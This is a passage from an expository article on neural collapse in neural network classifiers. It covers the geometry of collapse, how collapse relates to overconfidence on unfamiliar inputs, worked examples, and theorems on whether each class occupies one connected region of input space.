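# Neural collapse and overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

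## What are neural collapse, confidence and unfamiliar inputs?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in many neural network classifiers late in training. A classifier turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a feature vector, then uses that vector to predict a class. If training continues long after the network classifies every training example correctly, the feature vectors of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out into a symmetric arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho named the pattern and documented it in image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes it from model collapse, a failure of generative models that train on their own output.

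Classifiers can also make near-certain predictions on inputs unlike anything in their training data. A network trained to tell cats from trucks may label a photograph of a house number "truck" with 99% confidence. Collapse gathers the training examples of a class at a point where confidence is close to 1, so it is a plausible cause of this overconfidence.

### Confidence, calibration and detection

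Write x for an input and h(x) for its feature vector, which has d coordinates. Every layer of the network except the last takes part in computing h. The last layer, the linear head, has a weight vector wₖ and a bias bₖ for each of the K classes, and it gives each class a score, or logit:

zₖ = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

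The network predicts the class with the largest pₖ, and that value is its confidence. Each pₖ depends only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves pₖ unchanged.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. No finite logits give a probability of exactly 1, so the loss stays above zero and training can keep reducing it even after every prediction is right. Training beyond that point is called the terminal phase. Papyan and colleagues dated its start from the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for the large image collection ImageNet. They set the thresholds below 100% because mislabelled images can keep a network from a perfect score.

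The softmax formula does not guarantee that a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between the two. When a calibrated network makes predictions with confidence near 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. A network is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

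An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input is one from outside the training distribution. Some unfamiliar inputs still belong to one of the network's classes, such as a pencil sketch of a cat shown to a network trained on photographs of cats and other animals. Others belong to none of the classes, so any label is wrong and high confidence is misleading. Good calibration on familiar data does not ensure good calibration on unfamiliar inputs.

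A detector is a rule that scores inputs so that a user can flag the unfamiliar ones. The simplest detector treats low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The standard measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs get confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.90 and 0.60. The unfamiliar input has the lower confidence in five of the six possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

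A high AUROC alone doesn't show which differences between inputs a detector relies on. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes a detector of unfamiliar documents with an AUROC of 91% to 97%. It had precomputed distances for only about 500 common words and word pieces, and gave all others a default value. It scored well because the unfamiliar documents contained more words and word pieces that received the default. When only the 500 or so with precomputed distances were scored, the AUROC fell to between 36% and 45%, which is worse than guessing.

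### The four properties

Let μₖ be the class mean, the average feature vector of class k's training examples. Let g be the average of all the class means, and let mₖ = μₖ − g be the class mean as seen from that centre. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets with equal class sizes, and kept the most accurate network for each combination. As training went on they observed four tendencies:

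1. The features of each class shrink to the class mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ over the training examples, tends to zero. The usual measure compares it with the covariance Σ_B of the class means: tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where † marks a pseudoinverse.
2. The class means form a simplex arrangement (in full, a simplex equiangular tight frame). All the mₖ come to have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to −1/(K − 1).
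3. The head's weights align with the class means, so that wₖ = αmₖ with the same factor α for every class.
4. The head picks the nearest class mean: the class with the largest zₖ is the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μₖ‖.

With two classes, the simplex arrangement is a pair of opposite points; with three, an equilateral triangle; and with four, a regular tetrahedron. With ten, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees. In each case, the angle is the largest that all pairs of means can share. The K centred means sum to zero. If they all have length r and the cosine between any two is c, the squared length of their sum is Kr² + K(K − 1)r²c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1).

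Evidence for the second property has to come from the individual cosines agreeing with one another, because their average equals −1/(K − 1) for any centred vectors of equal length, trained or not. Abrahao shows this and withdraws some earlier claims of collapse for that reason. Papyan and colleagues measured the agreement and found that the standard deviation of the cosines across pairs of classes fell towards zero.

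The fourth property follows from the others once the biases cancel the centre g. The head then picks the class with the largest mₖ · (h − g). Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h − g‖² − 2mₖ · (h − g) + ‖mₖ‖²

The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the largest product goes with the smallest distance.

None of the four measurements involved unfamiliar inputs. The first three use only training examples, and the class means are averages over the training set. For the fourth, Papyan and colleagues also compared the head's choice with the nearest training mean on held-out test images. Disagreement shrank there too, but those images came from the same datasets as the training images.

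### The confidence of a collapsed network

Collapse fixes the logits at a class mean almost completely. Suppose that it is complete and that the biases cancel g, so that zₖ = wₖ · (h − g) up to a constant that all classes share. Let s be the product of the two common lengths, s = ‖w‖‖m‖, and take a feature vector that sits exactly at μₖ. The vector wₖ points the same way as mₖ, so the class's own logit is s. Every other weight vector meets mₖ at a cosine of −1/(K − 1), so every other logit is −s/(K − 1). The gap is s + s/(K − 1) = sK/(K − 1), and the softmax gives

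confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−sK/(K − 1)))

For K = 10 and s = 10, the gap is 100/9, or about 11.1. The exponential is then about 0.000015, nine of them add up to about 0.00013, and the confidence is about 0.9999. Confidence depends strongly on s, dropping to 0.97 at s = 5 and 0.25 at s = 1. It also depends on the number of classes, and with 1,000 classes and s = 10 it is 0.96. If the origin of feature space is at g, a feature vector at the origin has equal logits for all classes, so its confidence is 1/K, or 0.1 for K = 10.

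An inequality in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) helps to explain why training favours this symmetry. For a given average gap between the correct logit and the rest, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal, as they are in the simplex arrangement. The loss alone does not limit s. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, notes that once a network classifies everything correctly, multiplying its outputs by an ever larger factor drives the loss to zero. In practice, weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, limits the scale.

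### When collapse appears

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers expect collapse: no more than d + 1 classes, equal numbers of examples per class, clean labels, and training that continues past zero error towards zero loss.

The limit on classes arises because K points can form a regular simplex only in K − 1 or more dimensions. When there are enough dimensions, *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2020) proves that the simplex arrangement gives the lowest possible loss for feature vectors that can lie anywhere on a sphere. With more classes than the dimensions allow, features still collapse but onto other shapes, according to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026). *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) characterises the result as the arrangement that maximises the smallest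 margin between any class and the rest.

Unequal class sizes also distort the geometry. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) finds that when the ratio of large to small class sizes exceeds a threshold, the weight vectors of all the small classes become identical, and the network gives those classes equal probabilities for every input. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) puts this threshold at around 100 with strong weight decay and above 1,000 with weak decay.

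Long training is necessary for neural collapse but may not be enough. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) describes a network trained with cross-entropy for 600 epochs. It reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 10, but its ratio of within-class to between-class variance never fell below 0.076, and the criterion for collapse was 0.01. The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, also matters. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,900 training runs, in which networks needed weight decay to approach collapse in any practical training time. The widely used optimiser AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, did not produce full collapse. Some AdamW networks had tight classes and a near-simplex arrangement, but their weights did not align with the class means. The nearest-mean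 property held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, with or without the other three properties, so it is poor evidence of collapse on its own.

No real network reaches exactly zero on these measures, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the pattern is visible well before it is complete. The confidence formula is therefore an idealisation that real networks match to different degrees.

### Language models

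A language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each token in its vocabulary is a class. Wu and Papyan explain that it meets none of the four conditions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than the number of feature dimensions in either model. Some tokens are vastly more common than others. The same text can have several correct continuations. In the children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three-quarters of the time. Training also usually stops after a few epochs, long before the loss nears zero.

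Wu and Papyan trained small models (3.4 to 205 million parameters) on those stories. Larger models and longer training led to less within-class variation, more evenly spread class means and closer agreement with the nearest-mean rule, but the weights did not align with the class means. The drop in within-class variation is open to doubt because their measure divides a squared spread by the fourth power of the distance between class means. It therefore falls if the whole feature space expands, and they report that the class means grow longer with width and training. Abrahao had found a 145-fold improvement with scale using a measure of the same form, but a factor of 64 came from the squared ratio of feature dimensions. With a scale-free measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

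Abrahao's newer measurements cover 14 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, in a layer just before the last. In 13 of them, between 79% and 91% of the variance in the features lay within a token's class, and in the other, 69% did. Full collapse would bring that share to zero. The share does not shrink steadily as models get larger. Abrahao argues that this variation is stored information about context, and proves a version of the claim for pairs of tokens. If the choice between two tokens depends on the preceding text, a linear head can express the choice only if the features vary with that text.

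The transformer architecture, the standard design for language models, does not seem to prevent neural collapse. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on toy languages in which each input has exactly one correct continuation. In the simplest language, 800 inputs, each naming a shade and a shape, map to eight labels such as "red circle". Early in training, the features of labels that shared a colour or a shape lay closer together. Later, in models with enough capacity, this structure faded and the features moved towards the simplex arrangement, where a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star.

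### Inputs the network has never seen

The head applies the same arithmetic to every feature vector, whatever input produced it. If the feature vector of a house-number photograph equals the class mean for trucks, a collapsed network with ten classes and s = 10 classifies the photograph as a truck with confidence 0.9999. If the feature vector is at the origin, the confidence is 0.1. The four properties do not determine which of these happens, and neither does the standard theory, since the model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) defines features only for the training set. Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs have had mixed results. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites one group that found these inputs harder to separate from familiar ones in networks close to collapse, and another that built a detector using the collapsed geometry. This leaves the question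 of whether the geometry causes high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

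## Does collapse force a class into one region?

Neural collapse does not force the inputs a network assigns to a class into one connected region. It fixes the feature vectors of the training examples, but a network can send very different inputs to the same feature vector. Some theorems guarantee one region per class, but each also restricts the network or the training data.

### From feature space back to the inputs

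Under complete collapse, h(xᵢ) = μₖ for every training example xᵢ, where k is the class of xᵢ. The other properties of collapse concern the class means and the head, so collapse does not determine h(x) for any input x outside the training set.

In feature space, a class's decision region cannot split into separate pieces. The network predicts class k where its logit zₖ exceeds every other logit. Each logit is a linear function of the feature vector plus a constant, so zₖ > zⱼ holds on one side of a flat boundary. The region for class k is the overlap of K − 1 such half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proves this for every linear head with a softmax, whether or not the network has collapsed. The region where pₖ exceeds a confidence threshold is also convex,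 because 1/pₖ = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₖ) is a convex function of the feature vector, and the points where a convex function stays below a fixed value form a convex set.

The network assigns an input to class k when h sends it into this convex region. The set of all such inputs is the region's preimage, which can be in several pieces even though the region is connected. If x and x′ are two training examples of class A, then under collapse h sends both to μ_A. Along any continuous path of inputs from x to x′, the feature vector therefore traces a loop that starts and ends at μ_A. If the loop stays inside A's convex region, the network assigns every input on the path to A. But collapse fixes only the loop's endpoints, so the loop can leave the region, and the path then crosses into another class. If this happens on every path from x to x′, the two examples lie in separate regions of input space.

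Certain architectures rule out separate pieces. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every class region is connected if three conditions hold:

- The first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank, which almost all matrices do.
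- The activation function is continuous, always increases, and takes every real value.

Under these conditions, the preimage of a connected open set through any one layer is also connected, so connectedness carries back layer by layer from the head to the input. Leaky ReLU, max(t, αt) with α between 0 and 1, meets the activation condition, but ordinary ReLU, max(t, 0), does not because it is flat for negative t. The guarantee no longer holds if a hidden layer has even one more unit than the input has coordinates. The theorem holds for any weights, trained or random, so it does not depend on collapse. Nguyen and colleagues recommend making at least one layer wider than the input, since even the best possible classifier for a problem may need disconnected regions.

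### A network with one input

A network whose input x is a single number can show exact collapse and two regions for one class. Class A has training examples at x = −2 and x = 2, and class B has one at x = 0. The feature is also a single number:

h(x) = |x| − 1 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1

This is a linear readout of two hidden units, so the hidden layer is one unit wider than the input. The head has logits z_A = 5h and z_B = −5h. All four properties of collapse hold exactly:

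1. Both A examples have the feature 1, since h(−2) = h(2) = 1, and the B example has the feature −1. The within-class covariance is zero.
2. The class means are 1 and −1, and their average g is 0. The means have equal length and the cosine between them is −1, which is −1/(K − 1) for K = 2. Class A has twice as many examples as B, but g averages the class means, so each class counts once.
3. The head's weights, 5 and −5, are the class means multiplied by the same factor, α = 5.
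4. The head picks A when h is positive, which is also when h is closer to 1 than to −1.

The logit gap is 10 at every training example, so the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−10)), or about 0.99995, and the average loss is about 0.000045. The network predicts A when x is below −1 or above 1, so A has two regions with B between them. A confidence threshold of 0.99 shrinks A's regions to x below −1.46 and x above 1.46, but there are still two.

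Any classifier on a line that labels −2, 0 and 2 as A, B and A needs two A regions, so the data force the split in this example. A second input coordinate removes that constraint. If the same examples are at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), the feature |x₁| − 1 gives A two half-planes with a strip of B between them. The feature |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 has the same value as the first at each example, but it makes A everything outside a diamond around the origin, which is one connected region. Both classifiers have the same training features and head, and therefore the same collapse, but different numbers of A regions.

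### An extra region that training measures miss

Now return to one input and remove the example at −2, so that A has only the example at 2 and B has only the one at 0. The features |x| − 1 and x − 1 agree on both examples. With the same head, they give different predictions elsewhere:

| x | Prediction with h = \|x\| − 1 | Prediction with h = x − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | A, confidence 0.99995 | B, confidence above 0.99999 |
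| −1 | tie, confidence 0.5 | B, confidence above 0.99999 |
| 0 (training example of B) | B, confidence 0.99995 | B, confidence 0.99995 |
| 1 | tie, confidence 0.5 | tie, confidence 0.5 |
| 2 (training example of A) | A, confidence 0.99995 | A, confidence 0.99995 |

The network with |x| − 1 confidently predicts A in the region left of −1, which contains no training data. The network with x − 1 is also very confident there, but predicts B. Both networks have the same training loss and the same value on every measure of collapse, because those measures use only the training features and the head.

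Weight decay does not distinguish between the two networks either. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), they differ only in the sign of one readout weight, which does not affect the penalty. Weight decay would favour a third network, with the feature ReLU(x) − 1, because the unit ReLU(−x) outputs zero on both training examples and removing it lowers the penalty without changing the loss. Training can therefore favour some networks over others that collapse identically, but which ones it favours depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

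*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* reports a related result for full-sized networks. ResNet18 image classifiers were trained with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and L-BFGS) on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). All four collapse measures fell towards zero with every optimiser, but test accuracy differed notably. The paper's explanation is that infinitely many networks produce the same collapsed features on a given training set. An accuracy test could reveal the differences between these networks because they appeared on familiar test images, but an extra region far from all the data is harder to find.

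### The unconstrained features model

Most theoretical work on why collapse occurs leaves the input out. It uses the unconstrained features model, which *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* introduced. In a real network, training adjusts weights, and the weights determine the features of all inputs together. In the model, training moves the feature vectors directly, as if each training example had its own free point in feature space. The version in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* minimises

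(1/N) Σᵢ CE(Whᵢ + b, yᵢ) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

CE is the cross-entropy loss, yᵢ is the label of example i, and hᵢ is its feature vector. The matrix H collects all N feature vectors, W and b are the head's weights and biases, and the three λ terms act as weight decay. If the classes are equal in size and there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes, every global minimum is fully collapsed. If there are more dimensions than classes, there are also no other local minima where an optimiser could get stuck.

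This formula does not contain the training inputs xᵢ. For the three-example network, the model has one free number for each of the examples at −2, 0 and 2, and moving the example at −2 to −200 would change nothing. The model has no such number for x = −1.5, so it makes no prediction there, and the number of regions in input space is undefined.

The case for the model is that large networks are flexible enough to give their training examples almost any features. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* supports this with an experiment that replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. Wide enough networks still reached zero training error, and their features still collapsed, even though the images in each random class had nothing in common except the label. So a shared feature vector is not evidence that the inputs resemble one another. Whether those inputs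 form one connected region is a separate question.

*On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) shows the role of flexibility in a related model. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, so replacing each example's logits with its class average never raises the average loss. A sufficiently flexible network can make that replacement. If the classes lie a positive distance apart, some smooth function on the whole input space takes the required constant value on each class. That function is not unique. For example, if the required values are −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, then |x| − 1 and x − 1 are two of the many continuous functions that fit.

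E and Wojtowytsch also describe a case without this flexibility. As in the earlier example, three points lie on a line and the outer two share a class. They show that a shallow network, with one hidden layer and an activation that levels off for large inputs, cannot vary its outputs at the three points independently, so the argument for collapse no longer applies.

The worked example avoids this difficulty because its feature is a readout of the hidden units. The units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), output (0, 2) at x = −2 and (2, 0) at x = 2, so the two A examples have different representations at that layer. They have the same value, 2, only after the readout adds the two outputs. Whether collapse is possible therefore depends on the depth of the network and the arrangement of the data.

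### Shallow networks with one region per class

Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, keep the inputs in the analysis and ask which training sets allow collapse. They begin with a two-layer network, in which a layer of ReLU units without biases outputs the features and a linear head follows. The minimum of the regularised loss is collapsed only if each class k has a vector β such that β · x = 1 for every training example of class k and β · x ≤ 0 for every other example. This requires that a flat boundary can separate each class from the rest, however wide the layer is. With class A at −2 and 2, collapse is impossible because β · 2 and β · (−2) have opposite signs and cannot both be 1.

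In this restricted setting, collapse does imply one connected region per class. Under their conditions, each hidden unit that affects the output responds to the training examples of only one class. Let Sₖ(x) be the weighted sum of the outputs of class k's units, with positive weights. The class with the largest Sₖ(x) wins. The argument then has three steps:

1. Take any input x that the network assigns to class k, and let v be a training example of class k. Move from x to x + tv, with t growing from zero. Class k's units all respond positively to v, so Sₖ never falls. The units of other classes have β · v ≤ 0, so rival scores never rise. The whole ray stays in class k.
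2. Do the same from a second input y in class k. Once t is large enough, Sₖ exceeds every rival score along the entire straight segment from x + tv to y + tv.
3. Go out from x along its ray, across the segment, and back to y. The path never leaves class k, so the region is connected. Its confidence also stays above any threshold that both x and y meet.

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, reach a stronger conclusion about a narrower range of data. They analyse two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights and no weight decay, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume that any two training examples, measured from the origin, are less than 90 degrees apart if they belong to the same class and more than 90 degrees apart if they don't. The multi-class proof adds further conditions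 on the data and the initial weights.

In the limit, the features of each class collapse to a single direction, but their lengths can still differ. All the active hidden units for class k also point along a single vector uₖ. The limiting network assigns an input x to class k when uₖ · x is positive and, after each class's product is scaled by a fixed factor for that class, larger than the product for every other class. These conditions define an intersection of half-spaces in input space, so each class occupies one convex region.

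The condition on angles excludes the layout that needed two regions, because the A examples at −2 and 2 are 180 degrees apart even though they share a class. Both results for two-layer networks therefore guarantee a single region only when the training data are simple enough for one region to fit them.

### Deeper networks without that limit

Adding a third layer removes the restriction on the data. Hong and Ling show that a three-layer ReLU network can collapse for any labelling of the training examples if the classes have equal sizes, no two inputs are parallel, and the first hidden layer is wide enough.

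In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) study a network of the same form as the worked example, with a very wide layer of hidden units, a linear readout that produces the features, and a linear head. The activation is smooth and bounded, and the loss is the squared error. They prove that if the head's weight matrix W is well-conditioned, the features within each class have nearly collapsed wherever the loss and its gradient are both small. They also prove that gradient flow reaches such points. At these points, the feature vector of a training example with label y is close to a constant multiple of W(WᵀW)⁻¹y, which depends on the label and not on the input.

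Neither theorem restricts how the labels are arranged in input space, so neither limits the number of regions. The layout A, B, A on a line meets their conditions after small changes, such as placing two B examples just either side of 0, adding a constant second coordinate as a bias, and rescaling the inputs. A network that classifies those points correctly needs at least two A regions along the line, and the theorems show that it can still collapse. A longer alternating sequence of labels would need more regions.

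Wu and Mondelli also trained a network on classes that mix visibly different inputs, grouping MNIST digits by their remainder after division by 3 so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 formed one class. Within-class variation still became low. The connectivity theorem of Nguyen and colleagues does not apply to this network, because its first hidden layer had 6,272 units for 784 pixels. The low variation leaves open whether the 0s and the 3s occupy separate regions of image space.

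Later theory covers networks closer to those used in practice. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises proofs that certain regularised ResNets and transformers approximately collapse at their global optima, and that deeper networks come closer to exact collapse. In these results, collapse is still a property of the training features.

### When collapse comes with low test error

The unconstrained features model does not include test inputs, so it cannot connect collapse to test error. Theory that accounts for the data can make this connection, which depends on how well separated the classes are. Wu and Mondelli consider data in which a flat boundary separates each class from all the others with a fixed margin. They prove that, under a two-stage version of gradient flow, within-class collapse occurs and test error shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples n grows, roughly in proportion to log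 n/√n.

Hong and Ling show that collapsed classifiers can have low or high error in the same model, depending on the noise. Their data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, with random noise around each centre, and their classifier has two hidden units. When the noise is small relative to the length of μ, at least one collapsed classifier has an error of order 1/n², where n here is the number of training examples per class. When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples, collapse is always possible, even with heavy noise. In that case, the error of every collapsed classifier of this form has a lower bound that rises towards 50%, the rate for guessing, as the noise grows. These classifiers have one connected region per class, by the argument above, so a single region does not ensure that the labels inside it are right.

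Low test error does not ensure a single region, because it measures errors only on inputs from the data distribution, and a class can have another region outside that distribution. Suppose test inputs for A fall between 1.5 and 2.5, and those for B between −0.5 and 0.5. The networks with features |x| − 1 and x − 1 both classify all of these inputs correctly, but only the network with |x| − 1 labels x = −2 as A.

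## How does one class come to have several confident regions?

One class can come to have several confident regions when its label covers different kinds of input, which can lead a network to form a separate region for each kind. The network's layers can also fold distant inputs onto the same features, so that separate regions receive the same prediction. A third possible contributor is that the region for one class extends very close to examples of another, though this closeness alone does not create separate regions. None of the three depends on neural collapse.

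### Several kinds of input under one label

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how collapse affects differences within a class by training a network on labels that were too coarse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels collapsed as usual into five tight clusters whose means approached a simplex arrangement.

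Within each cluster, the features still reflected the original classes, so those of two airplanes were closer together on average than those of an airplane and a dog. Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two with an algorithm that didn't use the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the features to predict the resulting ten groups. It scored over 93% on the original ten-class test set, about as high as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the groups had been unrelated to the original classes, its accuracy would have been about 50%, the chance rate for choosing between the two classes in each cluster.

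A class can contain several separate groups even when the usual measure of collapse is very low, because that measure compares the spread within classes with the distance between classes. Suppose two classes have means at −50 and 50 on a line, and each class consists of two groups 1 unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance within a class is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26, and the variance of the class means is 50² = 2,500. Their ratio is about 0.0001, which is close to complete collapse. But the two groups in a class are ten standard deviations apart, so a clustering algorithm can easily separate them.

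The head's output is nearly the same for the two groups. With s = 10 in the confidence formula, the logit gap is 20 at the class mean, 19.8 at one group and 20.2 at the other. The confidence exceeds 0.99999999 for both groups.

The leftover structure was still present after 1,000 epochs of training, but Yang and colleagues found it in ResNets and DenseNets and not in VGG networks. Its strength varied with the learning rate, the weight decay and how different the merged inputs were. When the researchers trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar classes, the features of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. The features of crabs and lobsters also overlapped. Merging the 100 classes at random gave much clearer separation.

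These measurements, all made in feature space, show that a network can assign airplanes and dogs to one class while still computing slightly different features for them. They do not show whether the airplanes and dogs occupy separate regions of input space.

A class can also contain distinct groups without collapse. If a vector v is perpendicular to every difference wₖ − wⱼ between the head's weight vectors, adding v to a feature vector changes all the logits equally and leaves the softmax output unchanged. Two groups can therefore be far apart along v and still receive identical confidence. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes this kind of geometry in a model that matches images of organisms with text embeddings of their taxonomic labels. Variation within a species survived extensive training in directions orthogonal to the differences between species, and the paper concludes that the model does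 not undergo neural collapse. It attributes this to the text embeddings, which act as the class centres and already reflect the taxonomy's hierarchy, so the centres do not spread out into a simplex.

### Patterns of unit activity

Variety within a class might also survive in how units vary together. Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, looked for it in fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units. For each class, they computed the correlation between every pair of units in a layer across the class's training examples. They summarised these correlations with the maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects all the units without forming a loop. They then split each class at random into two halves and measured how much the two halves' trees differed.

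In the last hidden layer, the mismatch grew as the features collapsed. By the terminal phase it was 81 times its initial value on MNIST, 242 times on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), 61 times on CIFAR-10 and 14 times on CIFAR-100. As a share of the typical distance between classes, it rose from 3% to 63% on CIFAR-10. Over the same period, the usual measure of within-class variation fell at least a hundredfold on every dataset.

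Part of the change came from dead units, which output zero for every example of a class and so have no defined correlations. Late in training, between 24% and 56% of the last layer's units were dead for an average class, though most of them were still active for other classes. After Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto removed the units that were dead for many classes, the mismatch still reached 63, 217 and 47 times its initial value on the first three datasets. On CIFAR-100, only 161 units remained, and the mismatch was weakly related to collapse.

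The growing mismatch is weak evidence that distinct groups survive. Correlations stay the same even if every deviation from the class mean shrinks a thousandfold, so they can reflect variation too small to matter. Stable groups such as airplanes and dogs would also appear in both random halves and tend to make the two summaries agree. A large mismatch means that the pattern depends on which examples fall in each half. The clustering result of Yang and colleagues is better evidence of distinct groups, because the recovered groups matched real classes on test images. *Topological Neural Collapse* also used networks that minimised squared error instead of cross-entropy, and it reports correlations without claiming causation.

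### Classes with several centres

Some training methods give each class more than one centre, on the assumption that a single point cannot represent the variety within a class. Zhang and Gong (2024), in *Generating Multi-Center Classifier via Conditional Gaussian Distribution*, give the example of birds in different poses. Their method treats the head's weight vector for a class as its main centre and draws two extra centres from a Gaussian distribution around it. During training, the main centre receives half of the target probability and the extra centres share the rest. At test time, the network keeps only the main centre.

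Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.8% to 77.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 81.3% to 81.7% for Swin-T, a transformer. On CIFAR-100, the gains were between 0 and 0.3 percentage points. These gains are weak evidence about whether real classes contain several clusters, because the extra centres are random draws around a single mean and do not correspond to particular groups of images. The method may work mainly by adding noise to the training targets.

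Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fit several centres to each class, six by default. Their method, PALM, pulls each training example towards the nearest centres and moves the centres as the features change. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, PALM detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 89.3% for CIDER, a similar method with one centre per class.

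About 1.7 points of that difference came from how the methods score distance. When both used the distance to nearby training examples, PALM's AUROC was 92.1%. PALM also differs from CIDER in its training loss, but Lu and colleagues found that PALM itself did worse with only one centre per class. This supports the idea that ordinary classes contain several groups, at least in the features these methods learn. It does not establish how many, since the user chooses the number of centres.

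### When training merges the groups

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent can merge groups that share a label, so several groups do not always lead to several regions. Their data form q clusters in D input dimensions. The cluster centres c₁, …, c_q are at right angles to one another and have length √D, and each input is a centre plus random noise. Some clusters are labelled positive and the others negative. The network has one layer of ReLU units, half of which count towards the positive label and half towards the negative.

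Starting from small weights, gradient descent brings the weight vector of every positive unit close to

w = (λ/D) Σ₊ cⱼ

where Σ₊ is the sum over the positive clusters and λ is a positive number that can change during training. Since the centres are perpendicular and cⱼ · cⱼ = D, every positive centre produces the same output, w · cⱼ = λ. The units average the clusters and no longer distinguish between them, so the hidden features of the class nearly collapse.

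The averaged network predicts the positive label where Σ₊ cⱼ · x is positive and larger than Σ₋ cⱼ · x, the corresponding sum over the negative clusters. Each condition defines a half-space, so the inputs that satisfy both form a single convex region, however many clusters the label covers. This is possible because a flat boundary can separate the two labels here, unlike in the layout A, B, A on a line.

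The proof requires D to be at least of order q¹⁰, but averaging also appeared in a simulation with 10 clusters in only 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 after merging its classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet18 trained on the original ten classes, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new network on the two merged labels. Its weights correlated about equally with the mean features of all five classes in a group.

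By contrast, Yang and colleagues prove that, in a similar setting, the hidden features of two clusters with the same label remain clearly separate after gradient descent. Their data form four clusters with perpendicular centres, two for each label, and their network also has one hidden layer and small initial weights.

The activation function probably explains much of the difference. Gradient descent adds each example to a unit's weights in proportion to the slope of the activation at that example. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for every example that activates the unit, so all the clusters of a class contribute equally. The activation in Yang and colleagues' proof is z³/3 near zero, with slope z², so the cluster that already affects a unit most gains influence fastest, and each unit tends to specialise in one cluster. Whether training keeps the clusters apart therefore depends on the details of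 the network, even when the data and labels are similar.

### Layers that fold the input space

When a class does need several regions, a network can create them by folding. The one-dimensional example used |x| to fold a line at zero, so that −2 and 2 had the same feature. A deep network can repeat the operation. The function

t(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|

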